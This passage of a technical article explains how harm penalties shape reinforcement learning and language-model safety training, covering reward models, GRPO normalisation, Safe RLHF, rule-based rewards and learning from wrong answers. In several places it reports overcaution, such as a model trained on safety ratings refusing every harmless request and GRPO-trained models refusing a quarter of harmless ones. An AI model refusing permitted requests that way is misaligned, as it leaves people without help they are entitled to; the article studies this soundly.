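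The usual remedy is slack, which lets the agent do slightly worse than the best on the first objective. In *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022), the agent keeps its usual reward for actions within the slack and receives a penalty only for actions beyond it. With a slack of 0.001 on total harm, the robot in the table would take the quiet road. But the designer has to decide how much harm to allow, just as with a constraint. If the slack applies to each action separately, 100 actions with a slack of 0.001 each could add as much as 0.1 to the expected harm.

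### Blocking harmful actions

A prohibition makes the harmful action unavailable. Oh and colleagues use a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that could lead to a position where harm may be unavoidable. They prove that an agent trained with a perfect filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never causes harm. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, the filtered agents committed no safety violations during training and eventually performed at least as well as unfiltered agents.

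A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one, which is hard to achieve. On a street, it would have to account for everything a pedestrian might do. If the robot can rule out a collision only by staying in the depot, a filter that allows no risk keeps it there, as a strict ordering does. Filters are more practical for a robot arm behind a fence or a vehicle on a closed track, where engineers can work out in advance what could go wrong.

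Penalties are still useful alongside a filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If a robot can safely turn at most 10 degrees, the filter changes a turn of 15 or 50 degrees to 10. The robot gets the same reward either way, so it can't learn that 15 was nearly right. A common solution is to subtract a penalty proportional to the correction, which is 5 degrees for the first turn and 40 for the second. The paper cites earlier experiments in which agents with this penalty often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none. The penalty doesn't have to outweigh the reward for harm, because the filter has already prevented the harm.

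## How do penalties enter the training of language models?

Developers usually use other models to score a language model's answers, because nobody can list every bad answer it might give, whereas a robot's designer can write down −10 for a collision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers in line with those comparisons. Developers then add penalties to these scores, and the language model learns from the totals.

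### Scores without a zero

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If R(y, x) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that people prefer the first answer to the second is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(y_1, x) - R(y_2, x))}}$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026). For example, scores of 3 and 1 give an 88% probability that the first answer is preferred, and so do scores of −7 and −9. Comparisons therefore don't determine where zero is, so a negative score doesn't mean that an answer is bad.

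The constant can even vary between prompts, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 2 might belong to the best answer to one question and the worst answer to another. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) subtracted the score of each prompt's ideal answer before looking at scores across prompts in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

A low score therefore means that an answer is worse than the alternatives. If two answers both explain how to build a bomb, people still have to pick one, and training raises its score. The scores also depend on which comparisons the data contains. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on human safety ratings, and it refused every harmless request in their test. The data had too few examples of a refusal ranked below a helpful answer.

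Labelling each answer as good or bad supplies the missing zero. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people which of two answers was more harmful and also whether each was safe. They trained a cost model C to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), y_w is the more harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is Bradley-Terry again. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. If a harmful answer has a cost of 3 and a safe one a cost of 1, the total is 1.49. Subtracting 2 from both costs doesn't affect the first term, but it lowers the total to 0.75 because the two answers are now on opposite sides of zero.

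### Penalties in common use

Developers penalise many things besides harm:

| What the penalty discourages | Common form |
|---|---|
| Moving away from the starting model | An amount that grows with the distance |
| Long answers | Less reward for more words |
| Broken format, such as a missing tag | A score of 0 instead of 1 |
| Gibberish | A fixed negative number |
| Breaking a content rule, or refusing a harmless request | A score from another model acting as judge |

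Several penalties in language model training withhold a reward instead of subtracting from it. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), the total reward is a safety score multiplied by a format score of 0 or 1, so a safe answer in the wrong format earns nothing. *C-GRPO* (2026), by contrast, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a negative reward of −1 for an answer with fewer than five tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer than eight different characters.

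The penalty for moving away from the starting model uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With π as the model in training, π_ref as the starting model and β as the penalty's weight, training maximises

$$E[R(y, x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}), \qquad D_{KL} = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL penalty keeps training from changing the model too abruptly, but it doesn't measure harm. Suppose the starting model answers some request harmfully 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. Cutting the harmful answers to 1% gives a divergence of 0.31, and so does raising them to 68%. Leaving them at 30% gives a divergence of zero. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the KL penalty only to harmless requests, where the starting model's behaviour is worth keeping.

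### Why the size of a penalty can vanish

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers. The algorithm uses the group's average reward as the baseline and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose seven of eight answers are harmless and score 1, while the eighth is harmful and scores −1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the harmful answer's advantage is −1.75/0.66 = −2.65, and each of the others gets +0.38. If the harmful answer scores −100 instead, it is much further from the mean, but the standard deviation rises to 33.4, so the advantages are still −2.65 and +0.38.

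*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G answers can be larger in magnitude than √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight answers. When seven of the eight scores are equal, even a tiny penalty on the remaining answer gives it an advantage of −2.65. *ViRA* (2026), which uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, describes a group of twelve correct answers in which one receives a small penalty, such as for zooming in on an image once more. That answer's advantage is −3.18 however small the penalty, and a harmful answer in its place would get the same advantage.

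How often the harm occurs does affect the advantage:

| Harmful answers out of eight | Advantage of each harmful answer | Advantage of each harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are harmful and score the same, none is penalised, just as if all eight had been harmless. When Chen and colleagues trained models on harmful requests, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. If p is the chance that an answer is safe, the chance of getting a mixed group is

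$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

If a model answers a request safely 1% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers has only an 8% chance of including a safe one. Grading harm by severity doesn't fully make up for the lack of a safe answer. If seven answers score −100 and the eighth scores −99, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes that harmful answer more likely.

Training can also make harmful answers more varied. Developers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over more answers. When every advantage is zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty affect the model. If the two have equal weight, a model that gave one harmful answer 80% of the time and another 20% would end up giving them 67% and 33% of the time. Chen and colleagues saw this in training, where unsafe answers to difficult requests stayed common and became more diverse.

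The new method adds a safe example answer for the model to imitate, among other changes. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the small open model Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers 38.2% of the time before training, 32.6% after ordinary GRPO and 3.2% after the new method. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ordinary GRPO did slightly better than the new method, cutting harmful answers from 52.3% to 18.8%, compared with 20.9%. But after ordinary GRPO, the DeepSeek model refused 25.6% of harmless requests in another test, compared with 0.4% after the new method.

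### What a large penalty does to the harmless answers

Raising the penalty also hides differences in quality. Suppose the seven harmless answers score 0.4, 0.5 and so on up to 1.0:

| Score of the harmful answer | Its advantage | Worst harmless answer | Best harmless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.06 | −0.71 | +1.30 |
| −1 | −2.51 | −0.15 | +0.86 |
| −10 | −2.64 | +0.29 | +0.46 |
| −100 | −2.65 | +0.37 | +0.39 |

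Changing the penalty from −1 to −100 strengthens the push against the harmful answer by about 5%. It also shrinks the gap between the best and worst harmless answers from 1.01 to 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing about which of them is better. Li and colleagues prove that this gap disappears as the outlier becomes more extreme. They treat extreme scores as errors and limit their effect with a curve that levels off. A developer who sets the penalty on purpose can avoid most of the problem by choosing a moderate value.

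Another remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant called Dr. GRPO and the DeepSeek-V3.2 model do this. In the example with seven scores of 1, the harmful answer's advantage is then −1.75 for a score of −1 and −88.4 for a score of −100. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that a model learned faster this way in a small diagnostic test. Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. But subtracting only the mean still gives no penalty to a group of eight equally harmful answers, and very large penalties again produce very large updates.

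*C-GRPO* subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts, which preserves the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. But a single score of −100 then shrinks the advantages of every other answer in the batch, including answers to unrelated questions.

Penalties can lose their size even outside unlucky groups. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that when rewards can take more than two values, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction of the average update. For example, if three equally likely answers score 1, 0 and −100 and two are sampled at a time, an ordinary policy gradient would update them in the proportions 34, 33 and −67, raising the first two almost equally. After normalisation, only the order within each pair counts, so the proportions become 1, 0 and −1.

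### Normalising each signal separately

Developers who have several rewards often add them up before normalising. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that this favours whichever reward varies most, and proposes normalising each reward before adding them. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA also normalise each reward first in GDPO. GRPO gives two answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. If the second answer earns 2 by meeting two separate requirements, GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41.

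Applying this to harm separates the weight of the penalty from the differences in quality. If, among the eight answers that varied in quality, the harmful one is about as helpful as the average harmless one, at 0.7, then helpfulness alone gives the harmless answers advantages from −1.60 to +1.60. Harm alone gives −2.65 to the harmful answer and +0.38 to the rest. Multiplying the harm part by 10 lowers the harmful answer's advantage to −26.5, but the best and worst harmless answers stay 3.2 apart. Liu and colleagues then rescale the advantages across the batch, so a heavy weight on harm still reduces helpfulness's share of the update.

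Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine separate normalisation with the adjustable multipliers of constrained reinforcement learning. If the rewards and penalties are added first, each multiplier also changes the shared standard deviation, and with it the influence of every other signal. They compared several methods on a driving benchmark scored from 0 to 1:

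| Method | Ordinary scenes | Harder scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, with any serious violation setting the reward to 0 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Multipliers, signals added first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Multipliers, signals normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Multipliers with an older algorithm that learns values | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising first helped, but the older algorithm, which doesn't use groups, did best on the harder scenes. Girgis and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics problems, with correctness as a constraint and brevity as the reward. Their largest model got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% with GDPO and 89.1% with the older algorithm.

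Separate normalisation doesn't remove conflicts between signals. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still adds the signals together before each update, so their effects can interfere. Separate normalisation also doesn't help when all eight answers are equally harmful. The harm part is then zero whatever its weight, but the helpfulness part still ranks the answers, so the update favours the most helpful one.

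### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harm earlier, during data labelling. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first ranking trained a reward model, and the second, together with the safety labels, trained the cost model.

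Training then maximised the expected reward while keeping the average cost, plus a margin d, at or below zero. Zero is a sensible limit because the safety labels put the boundary between safe and harmful answers at that value. The limit would be arbitrary if costs were learned only from comparisons. An adjustable multiplier set the weight on cost.

Dai and colleagues wanted to keep the cost of every answer below zero, but found this hard to guarantee, so they constrained the average cost instead. Since safe answers have negative costs, they can offset harmful ones. With no margin, nine answers at −1 offset one at +9. If every safe answer had a penalty of zero, safe answers couldn't offset harmful ones.

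The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the separate signals, because the researchers also searched for new prompts that drew harmful answers from the model and added them to the training data from the second round on.

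Two comparisons from the first round test the design more directly. In one, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, and training on the single preference improved harmlessness much less. In the other, the researchers kept the two models but fixed the weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4, which judged these answers.

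Later work has mostly changed the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three successors: HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme to models that handle images as well as text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty.

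### Rules and safe completions at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two ways of putting harm into the reward, one in 2024 and one in 2025, though its newer models may use something else. In the first, Mu and colleagues began with a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Another language model judged whether simple statements about an answer were true, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". They turned these judgements into features φ and added a weighted sum of them to the reward:

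$$R_{tot} = R_{helpful} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

The weights on the rules were chosen so that, wherever possible, a better answer scored at least 1 point more than a worse one. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above compliance. If the helpfulness model gives compliance a 4 and a polite refusal a 1, the rules have to shift the difference by 4 points to put the refusal ahead by 1. The penalty therefore depends on how highly the helpfulness model scored the harmful answer, and the damage that answer could do matters only through the ranking.

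The researchers tested three versions of a large model, and judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules produced a somewhat less safe model than training with human ratings, but it avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. Mu and colleagues used a simplified content policy for these experiments, so the figures don't describe how a product behaves.

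The second method did go into a product, GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer's helpfulness h and its safety s from 0 to 1 and multiply them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Minor or borderline violations get intermediate safety scores, and severe ones get 0. Here is how the formula might score four answers to a question about explosives:

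| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial instructions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Yuan and colleagues say that severe violations get stronger penalties, but no reward is negative. An answer can lose only the credit for its own helpfulness, so dangerous instructions score the same as a safe but completely useless answer. This also limits how cautious the reward can make a model. Suppose a detailed answer has a helpfulness of 1, with a 70% chance of being fully safe and a 30% chance of being a severe violation. It earns 0.7 on average, more than the 0.6 for general advice. If severe violations scored −1, it would average 0.4, and the general advice would score higher.

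Multiplication has an advantage when every answer in a group is severely harmful. All the rewards are then 0, so training doesn't favour the most helpful of the harmful answers, whereas it can if helpfulness and harm are added. But Girgis and colleagues' driving results suggest that a model learns little when any violation sets the whole reward to 0. OpenAI's graded safety score partly avoids this, because a minor violation still gets a higher reward than a serious one.

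In OpenAI's controlled comparison, when a request could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, a model trained on safe completions gave fewer unsafe answers than one trained to refuse. The two were about equally safe on openly malicious requests. Safe-completion training changed both the example answers and the reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed.

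## Do language models learn differently from penalised answers than from rewarded ones?

A language model can get better at mathematics even if its developers only penalise wrong answers. This works when the model already gives right answers fairly often and learns from answers it has just written. When right answers are very rare, or the answers come from an older version of the model, training that relies mainly on penalties is riskier. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer, and it may not apply to penalties for harmful answers.

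### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, started from a common set-up in which a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. They trained one copy of a model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. For comparison, they trained further copies on both kinds of answer, using GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO. The models trained on 7,500 problems from a collection called MATH, generating eight answers to each.

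The researchers then gave each model up to 256 attempts at new problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. These are the percentages solved by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on MATH and on a harder competition, AIME 2025:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
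| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on penalties alone did nearly as well as the standard methods on the first attempt. Training on rewards alone also improved the first attempt, but it made the model's answers less varied, and on MATH the untrained model overtook the rewards-only model by four attempts. The MATH results are more reliable than those on AIME, which has 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 46.7% is two problems.

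Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. They trained it to answer directly, to see whether it would draw on ability it already had. Rewards alone didn't improve its first-attempt score on MATH, but penalties alone raised it to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% the model gets when it reasons at length.

Zhu and colleagues recommend Weighted-REINFORCE, the method in the last row of the table. *AGPO* (2026) describes it as a reward of +λ for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. Training on penalties alone for hundreds of updates eventually made the model worse, but the weighted version, which keeps some reward, didn't have this problem.

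### Why does it matter which answers the model sees?

In theory, it shouldn't matter whether a language model is trained by rewarding right answers or penalising wrong ones. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to one, so raising the first has the same goal as lowering the second.

The difference must therefore come from the details of training. Each update uses a small sample of answers, and Zhu and colleagues made several updates from each batch, so the later updates used answers written by a slightly older version of the model.

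They analysed what a single sampled word does to the model's scores for possible next words. If the model chose word y in a wrong answer, and π is the probability it gave to each word, the scores z change in these proportions:

$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto +\pi_v\,\pi_y \quad (v \neq y)$$

Rewarding one good step can make other good steps less likely, whereas penalising a mistake can make them more likely. Suppose a model can continue a solution with good step A (30% of the time), good step B (15%), a common mistake (50%) or a rare mistake (5%). With an ordinary policy gradient update and a learning rate of 1, rewarding A raises its probability to 56% and lowers B's to 12%. Penalising the common mistake instead raises A to 43% and B to 19%.

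Over many samples, B would get its own rewards and make up the loss. But when the model gives eight answers per problem, a good method that it uses 2% of the time is missing from 85% of the groups of eight, and each reward for another method makes it rarer. This resembles the early commitment that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines. Rewarding only right answers amounts to using a low baseline, while penalising only wrong ones amounts to using a high baseline. Two models with the same incentives can therefore develop different habits, as Alex Turner suspected.

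Zhu and colleagues also point out that penalising a wrong answer hardly changes the probability of a word the model was almost certain to use, such as a grammatical ending, because 1 − π is close to zero. They add that the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, which protects it from overlearning problems it has mastered.

### When right answers are rare

When a penalty makes an answer less likely, the model's existing probabilities determine which answers replace it. Suppose training eliminates a wrong answer that the model gave 10% of the time, and the other answers share that 10% in proportion to their probabilities. A model that was right 60% of the time would then be right 67% of the time, but one that was right 1% of the time would only reach 1.1%, because nearly all of the freed probability would go to other wrong answers.

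Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested penalties on less familiar tasks and on a second family of models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and on logic puzzles, using a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model got right:

| Model and task | Before training | Wrong answers only | Right answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
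| Qwen, mathematics | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, puzzles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, puzzles | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Neither model learned to solve the puzzles from penalties alone, while both learned a good deal from rewards alone. Penalties kept the models' answers to the puzzles varied, as they do in mathematics, but the variety didn't help the models solve them.

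Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties work on their own only when a model is already good at the task. They class mathematics as a weak subject for Llama, yet penalties improved its score there slightly more than rewards did, which doesn't quite fit their conclusion. Llama's starting score of 32.5% may be high enough for penalties to work, even if it is low for a model of that size.

The final version of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* adds a Llama model, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. But *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on only right or only wrong answers damages reasoning, and that the damage grows with further training. This partly contradicts Zhu and colleagues, though they also saw penalties alone fail in long runs. *Rethinking Sample Polarity* also found that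 models trained on right answers reasoned more briefly, and that training on wrong answers helped models do well on problems outside the training set.

### Learning from old answers

Developers often train on stored answers, because writing and scoring new ones is slow. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the answers come from an older model μ and the update follows

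$$E_{y \sim \mu}\big[(r(y) - V)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where V is the baseline. With fresh answers, the choice of V doesn't change the average update. With old answers, it changes what the model eventually learns. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, a baseline of 0 makes the model imitate the right answers and ignore the wrong ones, and a baseline of 1 makes it learn only from the wrong ones.

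Arnal and colleagues proved where this training ends for a simple softmax policy with a separate score for each answer. If V is below the old model's average reward V^μ, the final policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y) - V) - \tau,\ 0\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the old model gave an excellent answer 5% of the time, a decent one 50% of the time and a wrong one 45% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Its average reward is 0.45, and the formula gives:

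| Baseline | Excellent | Decent | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 7.9% | 68.4% | 23.7% | 0.63 |
| 0 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 0% | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 93.6% | 0% | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

All four baselines improve on the old model, and the theorem guarantees that a baseline below the old average never makes the average reward worse. But with a baseline of 0.2, the model stops producing the excellent answer, so new answers collected for another round of training won't include it and the model can't recover it. With a baseline of 0, the excellent answer becomes more likely in every round and eventually dominates. A very low baseline is safe but makes training slow. At or above the old average of 0.45, the guarantee no longer holds, and the model usually ends up with a single answer that may not be the best one.

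Old penalised answers are riskier to train on than old rewarded ones because the push against them doesn't fade. The push on an answer's own score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the answer's probability, so it shrinks to nothing as a rewarded answer becomes certain but approaches full strength as a penalised answer disappears. This does little harm with fresh samples, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% turns up only about once in 1,000 samples. But a stored answer turns up every time the developer reuses the batch, so training keeps changing the model to avoid something it would hardly ever write. Arnal and colleagues add that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, because it may never have made those mistakes.

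Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ log π(y) to the objective for every stored answer, good or bad. Both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret the added term as imitation of the older model. On this reading, a low baseline helps partly because it keeps the model close to the answers in its data.

Arnal and colleagues' experiments with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B supported a low baseline. In a later comparison, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that their method averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%) but lower on AIME 2025 (14.2% against 18.5%).

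Asynchronous training, in which a model learns while other computers are still writing answers with an older copy, can also upset the balance between rewards and penalties. Advantages of +1 and −1 cancel out, but the loss multiplies each by the answer's average negative log-probability per word under the current model. If that average is 0.5 for the rewarded answer and 2 for the penalised one, the penalised answer contributes four times as much to the loss. *ASymPO* (2026) traces some training instability to this imbalance.

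Developers can still train on old mistakes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives a penalised answer less weight as the model becomes less likely to write it, and reports that using good and bad examples together improves accuracy and data efficiency. *Harnessing Negative Signals* first trains a model to imitate correct solutions from a stronger model, then adds the incorrect ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 83.1% on MATH-500.

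### Good words in bad answers

A wrong answer usually contains many good words. If a 100-word solution is correct until the last word, standard training gives all 100 words the same penalty, so it also discourages the 99 that a correct solution would share. The penalty barely changes the probability of words the model was almost certain to use, but it sharply lowers the probability of a clever step that had a 20% chance. If correct answers to the same problem also use that step, their rewards can offset the penalty, but training on penalties alone doesn't include those rewards.

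Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that the probability of correct answers sometimes hardly rose, or even fell, during GRPO training. They attribute this to penalising every word in a wrong answer equally. Their method uses the correct answers in each group to find the words in wrong answers whose penalties do most to hold down the probability of correct answers, and weakens those penalties. This improved mathematics scores for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

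The problem first drew attention in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected answer's from 10% to 0.1%, their ratio rises from 1 to 50 and the loss falls. But about 15 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, and the training example doesn't determine which ones.

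In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. In one of their examples, they trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The two negative words are so similar inside the model that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related squeezing effect. When training penalises an answer that was already unlikely, the model's most likely answer gains the most probability, as the main road did when the delivery robot was penalised for taking the footpath. In the example with four possible steps, penalising the rare mistake raises the common mistake from 50% to 58%, while good steps A and B fall to 28% and 12%. Ren and Sutherland use this effect to explain why running DPO for too long can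 make even the preferred answers less likely.

Zhu and colleagues' formula includes a factor π_y that makes the push on a rare word tiny, but their training objective divides by the word's earlier probability, which cancels that factor for fresh answers. The formula therefore doesn't rule out the squeezing. Their models may have avoided the worst of it because rare mistakes seldom appear in fresh samples.

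### Weighting gains and losses separately

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) gives good and bad answers separate weights. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after the psychologists behind prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so developers don't have to collect pairs of answers.

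Let ℓ be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began, and z the average of this shift across the model's answers. Training tries to raise

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z)\big) \ \text{for a good answer}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z - \ell)\big) \ \text{for a bad one}$$

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley-Terry model, λ_D and λ_U are the two weights, and β sets how quickly the curve levels off. The levelling off limits both rewards and penalties. Once β(z − ℓ) reaches 5 for a bad answer, pushing it down further has less than 3% of its initial effect. KTO therefore avoids the endless push that makes stored mistakes dangerous in Arnal and colleagues' method.

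Ethayarajh and colleagues recommended giving all the good answers together the same total weight as all the bad ones, or somewhat more. With ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer would get at least ten times the weight of a bad one. Prospect theory, by contrast, might suggest weighting bad answers about twice as heavily as good ones.

Later work hasn't settled on how much weight to give wrong answers relative to right ones. Zhu and colleagues gave wrong answers ten times the weight of right ones, while Arnal and colleagues recommend emphasising right ones. The two approaches are compatible, because Zhu and colleagues used nearly fresh answers from a model that was often right, and Arnal and colleagues used old ones. Wu and colleagues' puzzles show that fresh answers aren't enough to make emphasising wrong answers work if almost all of the answers are wrong.

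### Does this carry over to harm?

None of the experiments by Zhu, Arnal or Wu and their colleagues measured harmful answers, but Razin and colleagues tested refusals. They used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Many of the training pairs contained two refusals, so making the rejected one less likely also made refusals in general less likely and harmful answers more likely. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this.

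Whether penalising harmful answers works probably depends on what else the model is likely to say. A chat model that already refuses most dangerous requests resembles Qwen on mathematics, and penalising its harmful answers should mostly lead to more refusals. A model that nearly always complies resembles Llama on puzzles, and a penalty may only replace one harmful answer with another. This would help explain why Chen and colleagues' method, which adds a safe answer to imitate, worked so much better than ordinary GRPO on one of their two models.

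Harmful answers can also share most of their words with useful ones. A warning about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is similar to instructions for mixing them, so penalising the instructions could make the model worse at giving the warning.

Penalised answers are also harder to identify here than in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the model's other answers are. GRPO can reward an answer for being the least harmful in its group.

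The variety that penalties preserve is useful in mathematics, where one right answer in 256 attempts counts as a success, but it may be a problem for dangerous requests, where a single harmful answer may count as a failure. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. Reducing the rate to 0.1% still leaves a 23% chance. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight fresh answers would contain a harmful one to penalise, so the model would have few examples to learn from. Stored harmful answers would supply more, but using them would bring back the risks of learning from old mistakes.

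## Should penalties for harm be specified differently from rewards?

A single scale can express any degree of caution, provided the agent knows how likely harm is. Suppose a chatbot earns 1 for a helpful answer that does no harm, loses h if the answer does harm, and gets 0 for refusing. If the chance of harm is q, helping is worth

$$(1-q) - hq$$

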